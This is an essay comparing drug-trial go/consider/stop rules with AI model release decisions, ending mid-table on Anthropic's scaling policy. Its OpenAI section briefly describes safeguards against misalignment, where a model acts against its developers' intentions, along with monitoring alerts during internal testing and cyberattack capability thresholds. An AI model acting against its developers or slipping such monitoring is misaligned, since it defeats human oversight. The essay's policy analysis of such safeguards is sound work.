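# Minimal and Target Safety Levels as Decision Thresholds for AI Release

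## Minimal and target levels, and the decisions they feed

After a company tests an AI model, someone has to decide whether to release it, withhold it, or release it with limits on who may use it and for what. A test score is a reason for or against release only when compared with a level that counts as good enough. The developer can set that level before the tests or after seeing the results.

Drug developers face a similar decision at the end of a clinical trial, and they often set two levels beforehand. The minimal level is the worst true value at which the product would still be acceptable. The target level is the true value the developer is aiming for. Roughly, evidence that a drug reaches the target means "go", evidence that it falls short of the minimal level means "no-go", and anything in between means "consider", in which case the developer looks for more information before deciding.

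The question is less settled for AI companies. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on slowing the development of AI. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that it was also delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This condition sets a date but no safety level, so an outsider cannot work out which results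 would satisfy the company, or check afterwards whether it was strict with itself.

No leading AI developer appears to state its release rule as a minimal and a target safety level. The comparison with drug development is therefore an analogy. It is useful for judging how companies decide, but it does not describe what they do now.

### Target product profiles

In drug development, the levels usually appear in a target product profile, a document the developer writes before development to list the properties the product should have. It covers which patients the product is for, how well it works, its side effects, dose and shelf life, and often its price. A two-level profile gives each property both a minimal and a target level. The target column may be headed "ideal", "optimal", "preferred" or "optimistic".

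Companies first used such profiles for internal discussion and later in meetings with regulators (Charnaud, Moorthy and colleagues, *WHO target product profiles to shape global research and development*, 2023). In the United States, a working group of drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began discussions in 1997 and later recommended a common template. Under FDA's draft guidance, *Target Product Profile* (2007), the company writes the statements it hopes to print on the drug's label, lists the studies that could support each one, and brings the document to FDA staff for comment. Submission is voluntary, and the company can revise the profile as it learns more about the drug. FDA's agreement with a profile does not commit the agency to approve the drug.

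The FDA's template has a space for the target but none for a minimum, so a team using it has no stated point at which to stop. Profiles with one level are still more common in published research. *Facilitating the use of the target product profile in academic research* (Ibnidris, Liaskos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 138 papers that contained profiles. About 58% set a single level, 29% set a minimum and an ideal, and 2% added a third level for current practice. Only 17% explained how the writers chose the properties and their levels.

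It is hard to tell how much profiles improve drug development. Tyndall, Du and Breder (2017), in *The target product profile as a tool for regulatory communication*, searched the public review documents for 2,138 US approvals from 1999 to 2015 and found a profile in only 91. Most of these profiles first appeared around the time companies applied for approval, too late for FDA's comments to shape the main trials. Companies use profiles much more often internally but keep them confidential. Charnaud and colleagues cite a study in which submissions that referred to a profile received approval around 10% faster than others. The profiles may have sped up approval, or well-organised companies may be more likely to write them.

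Public bodies use the document differently. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes profiles to show companies and funders which products neglected populations need. The minimal level in these profiles marks the point below which a product is unlikely to be useful. For product classes still at an early stage, WHO instead writes "preferred product characteristics", which deliberately leave out any minimum, as WHO's *Target Product Profiles, preferred product characteristics and target regimen profiles* explains. WHO opens its drafts to public comment for at least a month and considers comments from product developers separately, according to its *Target Product Profile Directory* (2019). In March, WHO (2026) issued three new profiles for antibiotics against drug-resistant infections, each with minimum and preferred characteristics.

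Some of these bodies attach a decision to the minimal column. One example is the advance market commitment, which Kirby (2023), in *Target Product Profile (TPP) Playbook*, describes as a sponsor's contract to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if the product meets stated criteria. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2007) made the minimal standard for a pneumococcal vaccine the condition for receiving money under the commitment, and listed more advanced properties in a supplement as desirable but not essential. DNDi, a non-profit developer of drugs for neglected diseases, selects and advances its projects using decision matrices based on its profiles.

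Grand Challenges' *Multiplex Platforms to Assess Indicators of Micronutrient Status, Inflammation and Infectious Disease* is a profile for a laboratory test that would measure several signs of malnutrition at once. Its minimum criteria "provide the basis for go / no-go decisions", while its "optimistic" criteria describe a product with broader, deeper or quicker effects on health. For analytical specificity, which is how reliably the test reacts only to the substance it should measure, the minimum is 90% and the optimistic level is 95%. A third column, which gives reasons and open questions, notes that an earlier profile for nutrition surveys had set the minimum at 99%. The earlier group of experts, writing for much the same purpose, had therefore set a minimum above the later group's optimistic level.

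Kirby warns that a group that needs consensus can dilute its criteria until everyone can accept them. This pressure may produce such differences. Kirby still recommends the method well beyond health care and suggests it might be useful in fields such as energy, climate and software.

### Profiles at work

Four profiles illustrate the two columns. Two are teaching examples from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH): the *Example Target Product Profile (TPP) for a Small Molecule Drug*, for high blood pressure, and the *Target Product Profile* (2026), for nerve pain. The third is the antibiotic *Target Product Profile* from CARB-X, which funds early antibiotic development. The fourth is the vaccine profile that WHO (2020) issued in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

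| Product | Property | Minimal level | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drug (NIH) | Fall in systolic pressure | At least 10 mmHg | At least 20 mmHg |
| Blood-pressure drug (NIH) | Side effects | Similar to current first-line treatments | Fewer than current first-line treatments |
| Pain drug (NIH) | Pain relief | 40% lower pain score in 30% of patients | 70% lower pain score in 50% of patients |
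| Pain drug (NIH) | Nervous-system side effects | Minor or moderate | None |
| Antibiotic (CARB-X) | Margin over the effective dose | 3 times | More than 5 times |
| COVID-19 vaccine (WHO) | Efficacy | About 50% | At least 70% |

If the blood-pressure drug's true effect is a fall of 15 mmHg, it clears the minimal level but misses the target, so the developer has no reason to drop it but can't be sure doctors will want it. NIH's *Creating a Target Product Profile for New Drug Products* (2023) advises developers to check where the main result falls between the two columns once the preclinical studies are done. Trials can only estimate the true effect, however. A small trial that measures a fall of 12 mmHg may be compatible with a true fall of 8 or of 16, so statisticians set a permitted risk of error for each level, as in *A flexible multi-metric Bayesian framework for decision-making in Phase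 II*.

The safety rows contain two kinds of level, relative and absolute. The blood-pressure drug's level is relative to the treatments that doctors already prescribe. If those treatments improve, a candidate that would have passed last year can fail this year, and if they are harsh, the new drug can be harsh too. The antibiotic's level is absolute. The dose at which harm begins must be at least three times the dose that cures, regardless of how rival products perform. CARB-X calls this ratio a safety margin, but in AI model testing the term usually means a gap that a developer leaves between a measured result and a limit to allow for measurement error. For urinary infections, CARB-X uses both kinds of level, adding a requirement that safety be comparable to that of current treatments.

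If a developer compares a new drug with an older one that patients and doctors already accept, nobody has to work out from first principles how much harm is tolerable. But the new drug can then be as harmful as the old one, even if the old one's risks were too high. An AI developer could likewise require that a new model be no more dangerous than the models people already use, or it could set a fixed limit on the risk. Under the relative rule, one careless competitor can lower the standard for everybody by releasing a more dangerous model.

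Some properties have the same minimal and target levels. In the pain-drug example, both levels rule out the side effects of opioids and the stomach and bowel damage that common anti-inflammatory drugs can cause. A developer following the example may compromise, within limits, on drowsiness or dizziness, but not on these harms.

The vaccine profile is looser. For use during an outbreak, the minimal safety level requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks. For long-term protection of people at continuing risk, such as health workers, the minimal level requires a highly favourable balance of benefit and risk, with only mild, passing reactions. The acceptable level of harm thus depends on what the vaccine is for. WHO also allowed strength on some characteristics to make up for failing a minimum on another, though it thought a vaccine that failed several was unlikely to succeed. Failing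 a minimum therefore counted heavily against a vaccine but did not rule it out, as it did under the advance market commitment. Anyone who borrows the two-level profile for AI has to decide whether failing a minimum rules out release, and for severe harms that decision matters more than the exact number chosen as the minimum.

### The vocabulary of AI release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, a developer runs evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. For example, the developer may give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or send it harmful requests and count how many it refuses. The developer usually reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model that also describes the model's safeguards.

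Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring, and limiting access. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards, and several companies have published such thresholds in their safety frameworks. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants governments to use thresholds too, by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

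Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, and risk tolerance is the amount of residual risk that a developer or a society accepts in advance. These two terms are the closest equivalents to the columns of a drug profile. A capability threshold is different from a minimal safety level, because a model that has crossed the threshold but has good safeguards can be safer to release than a weaker model with none. The threshold marks the point at which more protection is required, but a further level is needed to judge whether that protection is sufficient.

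Unlike pain relief, residual risk is better when it is lower, so the minimal safety level is the highest residual risk that the developer will accept, and the target level is a lower one. Suppose a developer will accept misuse filters that let through 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, and aims for 1 in 100,000. Filters that let through 1 in 10,000 would fall between the two levels, like the drug that lowers blood pressure by 15 mmHg. The rate is only a proxy for residual risk, which also depends on how many people try and what they could do with the answers.

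### Another trial, or the public

A clinical "go" usually leads to another trial. Pulkstenis, Patra and Zhang (2017) designed the two-level method in *A Bayesian paradigm for decision-making in proof-of-concept trials* for the decision to start Phase 3, the large and expensive trials that normally come before an application for approval. Developers using the Global Health Network's *Proof of Concept Obtained*, a checklist for the same stage, estimate the probability that the drug will meet its profile, alongside their recommendations for Phase 3. If the "go" was a mistake, the sponsor loses money, and some consenting volunteers, monitored by doctors, take a drug that does them no good or some harm. The larger trial will probably reveal the error, and a regulator must still approve the drug before it can be sold.

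A "go" decision on release exposes the public to the model. A popular model can reach millions of people within days, and it can harm people who never used it or agreed to the risk. A developer that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall them. A chance of error that is reasonable before Phase 3 may therefore be far too high before a release, even if the calculation is the same.

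The case for using two levels in AI release therefore depends on some practical questions. How does the clinical rule produce its three verdicts, and how often are they wrong? What do AI developers already fix before they evaluate a model, and how do they turn its scores into a decision? How high should the levels be, and how large a chance of a wrongful release is tolerable? An average can hide serious harm to a few users or to bystanders, so whose risk should the levels measure? When a model falls between the levels, what limits should come with its release, and what evidence should justify lifting or tightening them? Will a company keep to its levels once a competitor is ahead? For which dangers are measurements good enough to base the release decision on two levels?

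## How the two-threshold rule works in clinical trials

Before a trial, a developer using the two-threshold rule sets a minimal level, a target level, a false-go risk and a false-stop risk. The false-go risk is the permitted chance of proceeding with a drug whose true effect is no better than the minimal level. The false-stop risk is the permitted chance of stopping a drug whose true effect reaches the target. Frewer (2018), in *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development*, gives AstraZeneca's typical values as 20% for the false-go risk and 10% for the false-stop risk. These values suit a company that would rather pay for another trial than lose a good drug.

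The approach goes back to Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues (2007), in *Model-based Drug Development*. AstraZeneca adopted its version in 2013, published it in 2016 and uses it throughout early clinical development. In 2017, Pulkstenis and colleagues put the method in Bayesian terms so that a team could directly estimate the probability that a drug meets its profile. The rule is still in use. *Adaptive Biomarker-Based Design for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Serra, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) starts from a cancer trial at the drug company Servier whose original plan used it.

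### The conditions for go, stop and consider

Once the trial is over, statisticians can work out a posterior probability, which is the probability that the true effect exceeds some value, given the data. Write L for the minimal level, T for the target level and P for a posterior probability. With the typical risks of 20% and 10%, the rule is:

- **Go** if P(effect > L) > 80% and P(effect > T) > 10%.
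- **Stop** if P(effect > T) ≤ 10%.
- **Consider** if P(effect > L) ≤ 80% and P(effect > T) > 10%.

The 80% is 100% minus the false-go risk, and the 10% is the false-stop risk. A team can also write the same conditions using confidence limits. It proceeds if the lower limit of a one-sided 80% interval is above L and the upper limit of a one-sided 90% interval is above T. It stops if that upper limit is at or below T.

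Under AstraZeneca's rule, the decision is "go" when the team is fairly sure that the drug beats the minimal level and cannot rule out that it reaches the target. The decision is "stop" when the team is fairly sure that the drug misses the target, even if the drug may well beat the minimal level. A "go" therefore doesn't require good evidence that the drug reaches its target, and a drug can get one with only an 11% probability of doing so. Frewer mentions that some teams add a "Super Go" for drugs that they are confident exceed the target, for instance when they want to skip a stage of development.

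When lower values are better, as with the rate of a side effect, the inequalities reverse. For the residual risk of an AI model, the first condition would be P(risk < L) > 80% and P(risk < T) > 10%, where L is now higher than T.

The Bayesian and confidence-limit versions agree when the statistician starts with no strong assumption about the drug, and the error rates then match those the developer set. The Bayesian version can make better use of the evidence by including results from earlier trials. But the chance of a wrongful "go" may then differ from the 20% the developer set, so the team has to check it by simulation.

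### Why the cut-offs differ from the levels

The levels describe the true effect, but a trial yields only an estimate, so the team needs to know which estimates lead to which decision. *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues, 2022) works through an example based on a real drug for mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. The trial measures the difference between the drug and the control on a standard scale of cognitive symptoms after 24 weeks. The minimal level is a difference of 2 points and the target is 3. The team accepts a false-go risk of 30%, so it needs only 70% confidence that the effect exceeds 2 points. It keeps the false-stop risk at 10%.

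With 80 patients in each arm, the team proceeds if the estimate is above 2.50 points and stops if it is below 1.78. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically is from the true value, is about 0.95 points in this trial. A normally distributed estimate is more than 0.52 standard errors above the true value 30% of the time, so the "go" cut-off is 2 + 0.52 × 0.95, or 2.50. It is more than 1.28 standard errors below the true value 10% of the time, so the "stop" cut-off is 3 − 1.28 × 0.95, or 1.78.

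Both cut-offs are lower than the levels would suggest. A drug can proceed with an estimate of 2.6, although the target is 3. A drug with an estimate of 1.9, below the minimal level, still gets a "consider" decision because the trial is too small to exclude a true effect of 3. An AI developer that copied the rule unchanged could measure a risk above its own stated maximum and still not have to withhold the model. For dangerous capabilities, most people would probably want uncertainty to count against release.

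To see how well a rule performs, statisticians calculate its operating characteristics, that is, how often it gives each decision at each possible true effect. In the Alzheimer's example:

| True effect | Go | Consider | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (no effect) | 0.4% | 2.6% | 97% |
| 2 points (minimal level) | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| 3 points (target level) | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The team chose the 30% and 10% risks. The rest of the table follows from the size of the trial and the distance between the levels. A useless drug almost never gets through, but a drug that is only just acceptable gets through almost a third of the time, and the team stops it outright in only 41% of trials.

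### The oncology example

AstraZeneca's standard example is a mid-stage cancer trial that compares a new drug with a control treatment. The outcome is progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. The median is 10 months on the control treatment. The team set the minimal level at a median of 12 months and the target at 14.6 months.

Cancer statisticians usually express such differences as a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which patients on the new drug get worse or die divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means the drug has no effect, and a lower ratio is better. If the rates stay constant over time, the hazard ratio equals the control group's median divided by the new drug group's median. The minimal level is then 10/12, or 0.83, and the target is 10/14.6, or 0.68.

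The size of such a trial depends on the number of events, meaning patients whose cancer has grown or who have died. Frewer compares two sizes. A conventional calculation with a 5% error rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect) gives about 173 events. Putting the rule's own risks of 20% and 10% into the same formula gives 126 events.

| True hazard ratio | Go / consider / stop with about 173 events | Go / consider / stop with 126 events |
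|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (target level) | 67.3% / 22.7% / 10.0% | 60.2% / 29.8% / 10.0% |
| 0.83 (minimal level) | 20.0% / 29.7% / 50.3% | 20.0% / 37.2% / 42.8% |
| 0.90 | 9.3% / 21.9% / 68.8% | 10.5% / 30.4% / 59.2% |
| 1.00 (no effect) | 2.1% / 9.3% / 88.6% | 3.1% / 16.9% / 80.0% |

The team fixed the false-go risk at the minimal level and the false-stop risk at the target level in advance, so both are the same in the two trials. At those two points, the larger trial's extra events reduce only the chance of a "consider" result. AstraZeneca treats a chance of 30% or more as unacceptable, reasoning that a trial should usually settle the question it was designed for. The larger trial just passes, with 29.7% at the minimal level, but the smaller one fails.

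*Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues, 2022) reports the cut-offs for this example as an estimated hazard ratio below 0.72 for "go" and 0.86 or above for "stop". These cut-offs do not fit the 30% cap that the paper also reports. In a trial with equal arms, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. For 126 events, that gives cut-offs of 0.72 and 0.86, so the published cut-offs belong to the trial that breaks the cap. For 173 events, the cut-offs are about 0.73 and 0.83. The difference is small, but it shows how easily a published rule can fail to match the error rates that justified it. An outsider could find this mismatch only because the levels, the risks and the number of events were all public.

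A false-go risk of 20% means that a drug exactly at the minimal level has a 20% chance of proceeding. The share of "go" decisions that are wrong also depends on how many of the drugs entering trials are weak. Suppose that half of a company's candidates are exactly at the minimal level and half are at the target. With 173 events, 20% of the weak drugs and 67% of the good ones proceed, so about 23% of the drugs that proceed are weak. If nine in ten candidates are weak, that share rises to about 73% under the same rule. Abellan and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the operating characteristics over a realistic spread of true effects, as well as calculating them at the two levels.

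Looking at the data early also changes the error rates. Frewer adds a check after 87 events, when the team abandons the trial if the estimated hazard ratio is 0.90 or worse. At this halfway point, the check stops 69% of drugs that have no effect, which spares many patients a useless treatment. But a good drug can also look poor early on by chance, so the probability of stopping a drug at the target level rises from 10% to 15.2%. A developer that tests repeatedly with the same cut-offs therefore runs a larger risk of error than the one it wrote down.

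### Variants of the rule

Statisticians have proposed several other ways to turn two levels into three decisions. They differ in which level each decision depends on, and the differences have large practical effects.

*Beyond p-values* (Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander, 2019) describes a dual-criterion design that combines a test of statistical significance with a "decision value", the smallest estimate that would justify continuing. The team proceeds if the result is significant and the estimate reaches the decision value, stops if neither is true, and otherwise treats the result as inconclusive. Unlike the minimal and target levels, which apply to the true effect, the decision value applies to the estimate. A drug whose true effect equals the decision value therefore passes about half the time, regardless of the trial's size.

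Roychoudhury and colleagues used the design in a lung cancer trial. Median progression-free survival on standard treatment was about five months, and experts thought that a new drug should add at least two, which gave a decision value of 0.7 on the hazard ratio. The minimum sample size is the one at which an estimate exactly equal to the decision value is just significant:

n = σ²z² / (null value − decision value)²

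Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and z is the point on the normal curve that matches the significance level. For hazard ratios, the formula uses the logarithms of the values, σ is 2 and n is the number of events. At a 10% significance level z is 1.28, which gives 52 events. The team chose 70 to improve its chance of recognising a drug with a hazard ratio clearly below 0.7. With 70 events, a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.6 had a 74% chance of a "go", and a drug with no effect had a 3.2% chance.

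*BOP2-DC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses posterior probabilities for both of its levels, a lower reference value and a "clinically meaningful value" that serves as the target. The team proceeds if both probabilities are high enough, stops if neither is, and reaches a "consider" decision if only one is. The developer can use software to set the probability cut-offs instead of choosing them by judgement. The software searches for the pair that gives effective drugs the best chance of a "go" while keeping false-go and false-stop rates within set limits. Zhao and colleagues also define a false-consider rate, the chance of a "consider" decision for a drug that is actually clearly futile or clearly effective, and advise developers to cap it.

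*GNG Tools*, a software guide from 2022, similarly modifies the rule of Pulkstenis and colleagues. Under the modified rule, a team stops only if the drug probably falls short of the minimum level and has little chance of reaching the higher one.

Under the method of Kang, Yamaguchi and Han (2026), the team proceeds if the drug probably exceeds the target, stops if it probably falls below the minimal level, and otherwise calls the result "gray", according to the software guide, *Overview of BayesianQDM*. The guide's example has 12 patients in each group, a minimal improvement of 10 percentage points in the response rate and a target of 20. The team needs 50% confidence for a "go" and 80% for a "no-go". If 30% of control patients respond, a drug exactly at the target gets "go" in 49% of trials, "gray" in 40% and "no-go" in 11%. AstraZeneca would reject such a design because its gray zone is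 too large, though it is hard to do better with 24 patients.

*A flexible multi-metric Bayesian framework for decision-making* (Dufault, Crook and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule of Pulkstenis and colleagues to several tuberculosis drug combinations at once. Its "go" condition has the same two parts as AstraZeneca's: a high probability of beating the minimal level and a probability of reaching the target that is not too low. In the preprint, the text of this condition describes the minimum acceptable value, but the formula mistakenly repeats the symbol for the target. A rule programmed from that formula would have no middle zone, because every combination that avoided "no-go" would receive "go". The published article has the correct formula.

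Dufault and colleagues also tested what happens when the early measure is a poor guide to the final outcome. Relapses take a year to count, so the early decision relies largely on how fast the bacteria disappear from patients' sputum. In simulations where this proxy agreed with the final outcome, the framework never advanced a poor combination. They then simulated a combination that cleared sputum 40% faster than the standard treatment but had an unacceptable failure rate of 10%. With 30 patients per arm, it received a "go" in 69.6% of simulated trials. They consider such an extreme mismatch very unlikely in tuberculosis, but the framework's permitted risks account only for sampling error, not for a misleading proxy. AI evaluations face the same problem because a score on test tasks is always a proxy for harm in the world.

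### What happens to products between the levels

Many products will have a true value between the minimal level and the target. In a small trial, such a product can receive any of the three decisions. As the trial grows, the estimate gets closer to the true value, and each rule gives one decision almost every time, which can be worked out from the rule's inequalities.

If a drug's true effect lies strictly between L and T, then with enough data P(effect > L) approaches 100% and P(effect > T) approaches 0%. Under AstraZeneca's rule, the team stops because P(effect > T) eventually drops below 10%, and the stop condition takes precedence even when P(effect > L) is high. Under BOP2-DC, the decision is "consider", because the drug probably exceeds L but probably doesn't exceed T. Under the rule of Kang and colleagues, the drug stays gray because it is neither probably above T nor probably below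 L.

| Rule | Go | Stop | Between the levels, very large trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frewer; Dufault and colleagues | P(> L) high and P(> T) not too low | P(> T) low | Stop |
| Zhao and colleagues | P(> L) and P(> T) both above their cut-offs | Both below their cut-offs | Consider |
| *GNG Tools* | P(≥ L) and P(≥ T) both above their cut-offs | P(≥ L) low and P(≥ T) low | Consider |
| Kang and colleagues, in *Overview of BayesianQDM* | P(> T) high | P(≤ L) high | Consider ("gray") |
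| Roychoudhury and colleagues | Significant, and estimate reaches decision value | Neither | Inconclusive |
| One-level rule in Abellan and colleagues | P(> L) high | P(< L) high | Go |

For the dual-criterion design, "between the levels" means between no effect and the decision value. The last row is a simpler rule that Abellan and colleagues describe, with a minimal level and no target. Under that rule, a product in the middle always proceeds in the end, because it only has to beat the minimum. So the same product, measured with the same near-perfect precision, can get "go", "consider" or "stop", depending on which inequalities the rule uses.

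Under AstraZeneca's rule, enlarging a trial can first raise the chance of a "go" and then lower it. Suppose the true effect of the Alzheimer's drug is 2.5 points, halfway between the levels. With 80 patients per arm, the result is "go" in 50% of trials, "consider" in 27% and "stop" in 23%. At about 235 patients per arm, the two cut-offs meet and the "consider" zone disappears. By then the chance of a "go" has risen to about 65%. Adding more patients lowers it, to about 28% with 1,000 per arm and about 9% with 2,000. A sponsor that knew its drug's effect was halfway between the levels would therefore have the best chance of a "go" with a medium-sized trial.

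Drug companies seldom collect enough data to eliminate the middle zone in AstraZeneca's rule, because mid-stage trials are too small and too expensive. An AI developer can run an automated test many thousands of times at little cost, so sampling error can shrink almost to nothing. The rule would then have no middle zone, and any model short of the target would receive a "stop", even if it is better than the minimum. A developer that wants such a model to remain a candidate for some form of release needs a variant of the rule that keeps the middle zone however much data the developer collects.

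"Consider" can mean either that there are too few data to tell where the product lies or that the data show quite clearly that it lies between the two levels. The variants do not always distinguish these meanings. AstraZeneca's "consider" mostly has the first meaning and disappears as the sample grows. The dual-criterion design's inconclusive result can have either. In the lung cancer trial, an inconclusive result was impossible with 52 events and became possible only when the team enlarged the trial to 70, because a larger trial can find an effect that is statistically significant but too small to matter. A very small trial can be inconclusive for the opposite reason, when the estimated effect is large enough to matter but not statistically significant.

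The two cases also call for different responses. If the data are thin, the developer should collect more. If the product is in the middle, further testing will only confirm it, and someone has to decide whether a middling product is good enough for some purpose. Abellan and colleagues suggest calling the clear case "intermediate" and reserving "consider" for the unclear one. They also note that a team may assign the clear case to "stop", "go" or further discussion, so long as it chooses before seeing the results. The separate label would be useful to an AI developer because restricting a release makes most sense when the model is known to be in the middle, and a model that nobody has measured properly may be much worse.

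### What the middle zone buys and costs

The usual argument for a middle zone is that it allows smaller trials. In the oncology example, the team needs 173 events if it accepts an undecided result up to 30% of the time. With the same risks of 20% and 10% but no "consider" zone, it would need about 470, on the same approximation that reproduces the published cut-offs. Frewer's tables show a similar reduction when the outcome is whether each patient responds to the drug. With a minimal response rate of 10% and a target of 25%, the team needs 35 patients for a trial with no middle zone and 20 for one with a middle zone of about 30%.

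The smaller trial is less likely to reach a correct decision. A cancer drug at the target level would proceed 67% of the time, compared with 90% in the larger trial with no middle zone. A drug at the minimal level would be stopped 50% of the time, compared with 80%. If the team kept its 173 events but allowed only a 5% chance of each kind of error, the middle zone would grow, and about 59% of trials would end in "consider" for a drug at either level. Reducing that to 30% would take about 430 events. A developer that wants the chance of wrongful release to be much lower than 20% should therefore expect either far more testing or many undecided cases.

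In small trials with yes-or-no outcomes, one additional patient can make a design worse, because the number of responders has to be a whole number and so the cut-offs move in jumps. With levels of 10% and 25%, a drug at the target has a 76% chance of a "go" in a trial of 15 patients but a 59.5% chance in a trial of 16. Frewer's tables therefore list the smallest acceptable size above which every larger trial is also acceptable.

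An undecided result does not stay undecided for ever. At AstraZeneca, a team in the middle zone may look at a secondary measure or at data on a competitor's similar drug. A company short of money may simply drop its middling candidates, while one with few other candidates may push them ahead. Sooner or later somebody decides, and may decide wrongly. Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024), in *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, argue that these later mistakes belong in the error rate. Let η be the chance of choosing wrongly after an undecided result. Then

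total false-go risk = direct false-go risk + η × chance of "consider" at the minimal level

and the total false-stop risk is the same sum taken at the target level. If the later decision is no better than a coin toss, η is 50%. In the oncology trial with 173 events, the true false-go risk is then 20% + 0.5 × 29.7%, or about 35%, and the true false-stop risk is about 21%. These are a long way from the 20% and 10% that the team wrote down.

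Wilson and colleagues studied pilot trials, which are small studies that test whether a full trial is feasible. They found that three-outcome designs were not generally more efficient than simple stop-or-go designs, and usually needed larger samples once mistakes made after a middle result were counted. In the oncology example, the three-outcome design seems to reduce the trial's size only when the team has good further evidence to turn to after a middle result. If the total risks are 35% and 21%, a two-outcome trial could match them with about 146 events, fewer than the 173 that the three-outcome trial uses. But if the further evidence leads to the right choice four times in five, the total risks fall to about 26% and 15%, and a two-outcome trial would need about 300 events to match them. Even this comparison leaves out the resources needed to gather the further evidence.

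Thömmes and colleagues likewise concede that the AstraZeneca trial's design carried a greater risk of a wrong final decision, even with a review of additional data. The team judged this risk acceptable at that stage of development, with another trial to come. A middle zone can still be worth having where it saves nothing, because it gives doctors, funders or patients a say in borderline cases that a single cut-off would settle by a tiny margin. Wilson and colleagues also see a use for it when the team can repair the product before going on, provided the team can predict how much the repair will help.

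How well a team decides after a "consider" result therefore matters at least as much as the numbers that lead to it. Abellan and colleagues advise teams to write down before the trial which further evidence they will use in the middle zone and how it will lead to a "go" or a "stop". If they don't, η is unknown, and the permitted risks in the protocol cover only the easy cases outside the middle zone.

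## What AI developers fix before they evaluate a model

Frontier AI developers also write rules before they test, and publish them as safety frameworks. These frameworks describe in detail what a dangerous model could do. They give much less detail, and hardly any numbers, on how safe a model must be before release.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also be out of reach for people without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Political persuasion does not qualify, so OpenAI handles it through its usage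 rules. The framework sets no levels for lesser harms, unlike a drug profile, which has rows for both mild and serious side effects.

Each area has two capability thresholds. For cybersecurity they are:

- **High**: the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.
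- **Critical**: given tools, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone.

A High model needs security controls against theft during development, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. If it is High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet decided what those safeguards should be, and its rule is to halt further development until it decides. It expected to revise the framework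 before any model reached Critical. OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Two weeks later, it designated its model Astra as the first to reach Critical (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

At both thresholds, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether they do. It considers how capable the model is, how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and how much risk other companies' models already create. If the group is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, it recommends deployment. It can also ask for further evaluation of the safeguards or, if it finds that they fall short, recommend stronger ones or a different kind of deployment. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

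Only one level underlies these options, although they resemble go, consider and no-go. The rule most resembles the simple clinical rule that has a minimal level and no target. A request for further evaluation corresponds to a "consider" result that comes from thin data. No option corresponds to a model that OpenAI has measured well and found acceptable but below target, because OpenAI states no aim beyond passing the test. AstraZeneca's teams need to be 80% sure that a drug beats the minimal level. OpenAI's group must be "confident", but the framework gives no percentage, so this could mean 80% sure or 99.9% sure.

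OpenAI plans to fix some numbers in advance. For each automated capability test, it sets an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. For each safeguard, it chooses a measure of how well the safeguard works and sets an "efficacy threshold". The efficacy thresholds are the closest thing in OpenAI's framework to a minimal safety level, but the company sets them separately for each deployment, and the framework's main text gives no values. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about the written rule, because OpenAI could choose lenient values without breaking it, though the company may hold itself to strict ones in practice.

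OpenAI has published a response time that shows what a more exact standard might look like. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity during training or internal testing. This works like a target level for a safeguard, although OpenAI gives no minimal level, meaning a delay so long that testing should not go ahead at all. OpenAI also has a decision rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so uncertainty leads to a pause.

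### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 has been in force since July, is built around a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Industry-wide recommendation |
|---|---|---|
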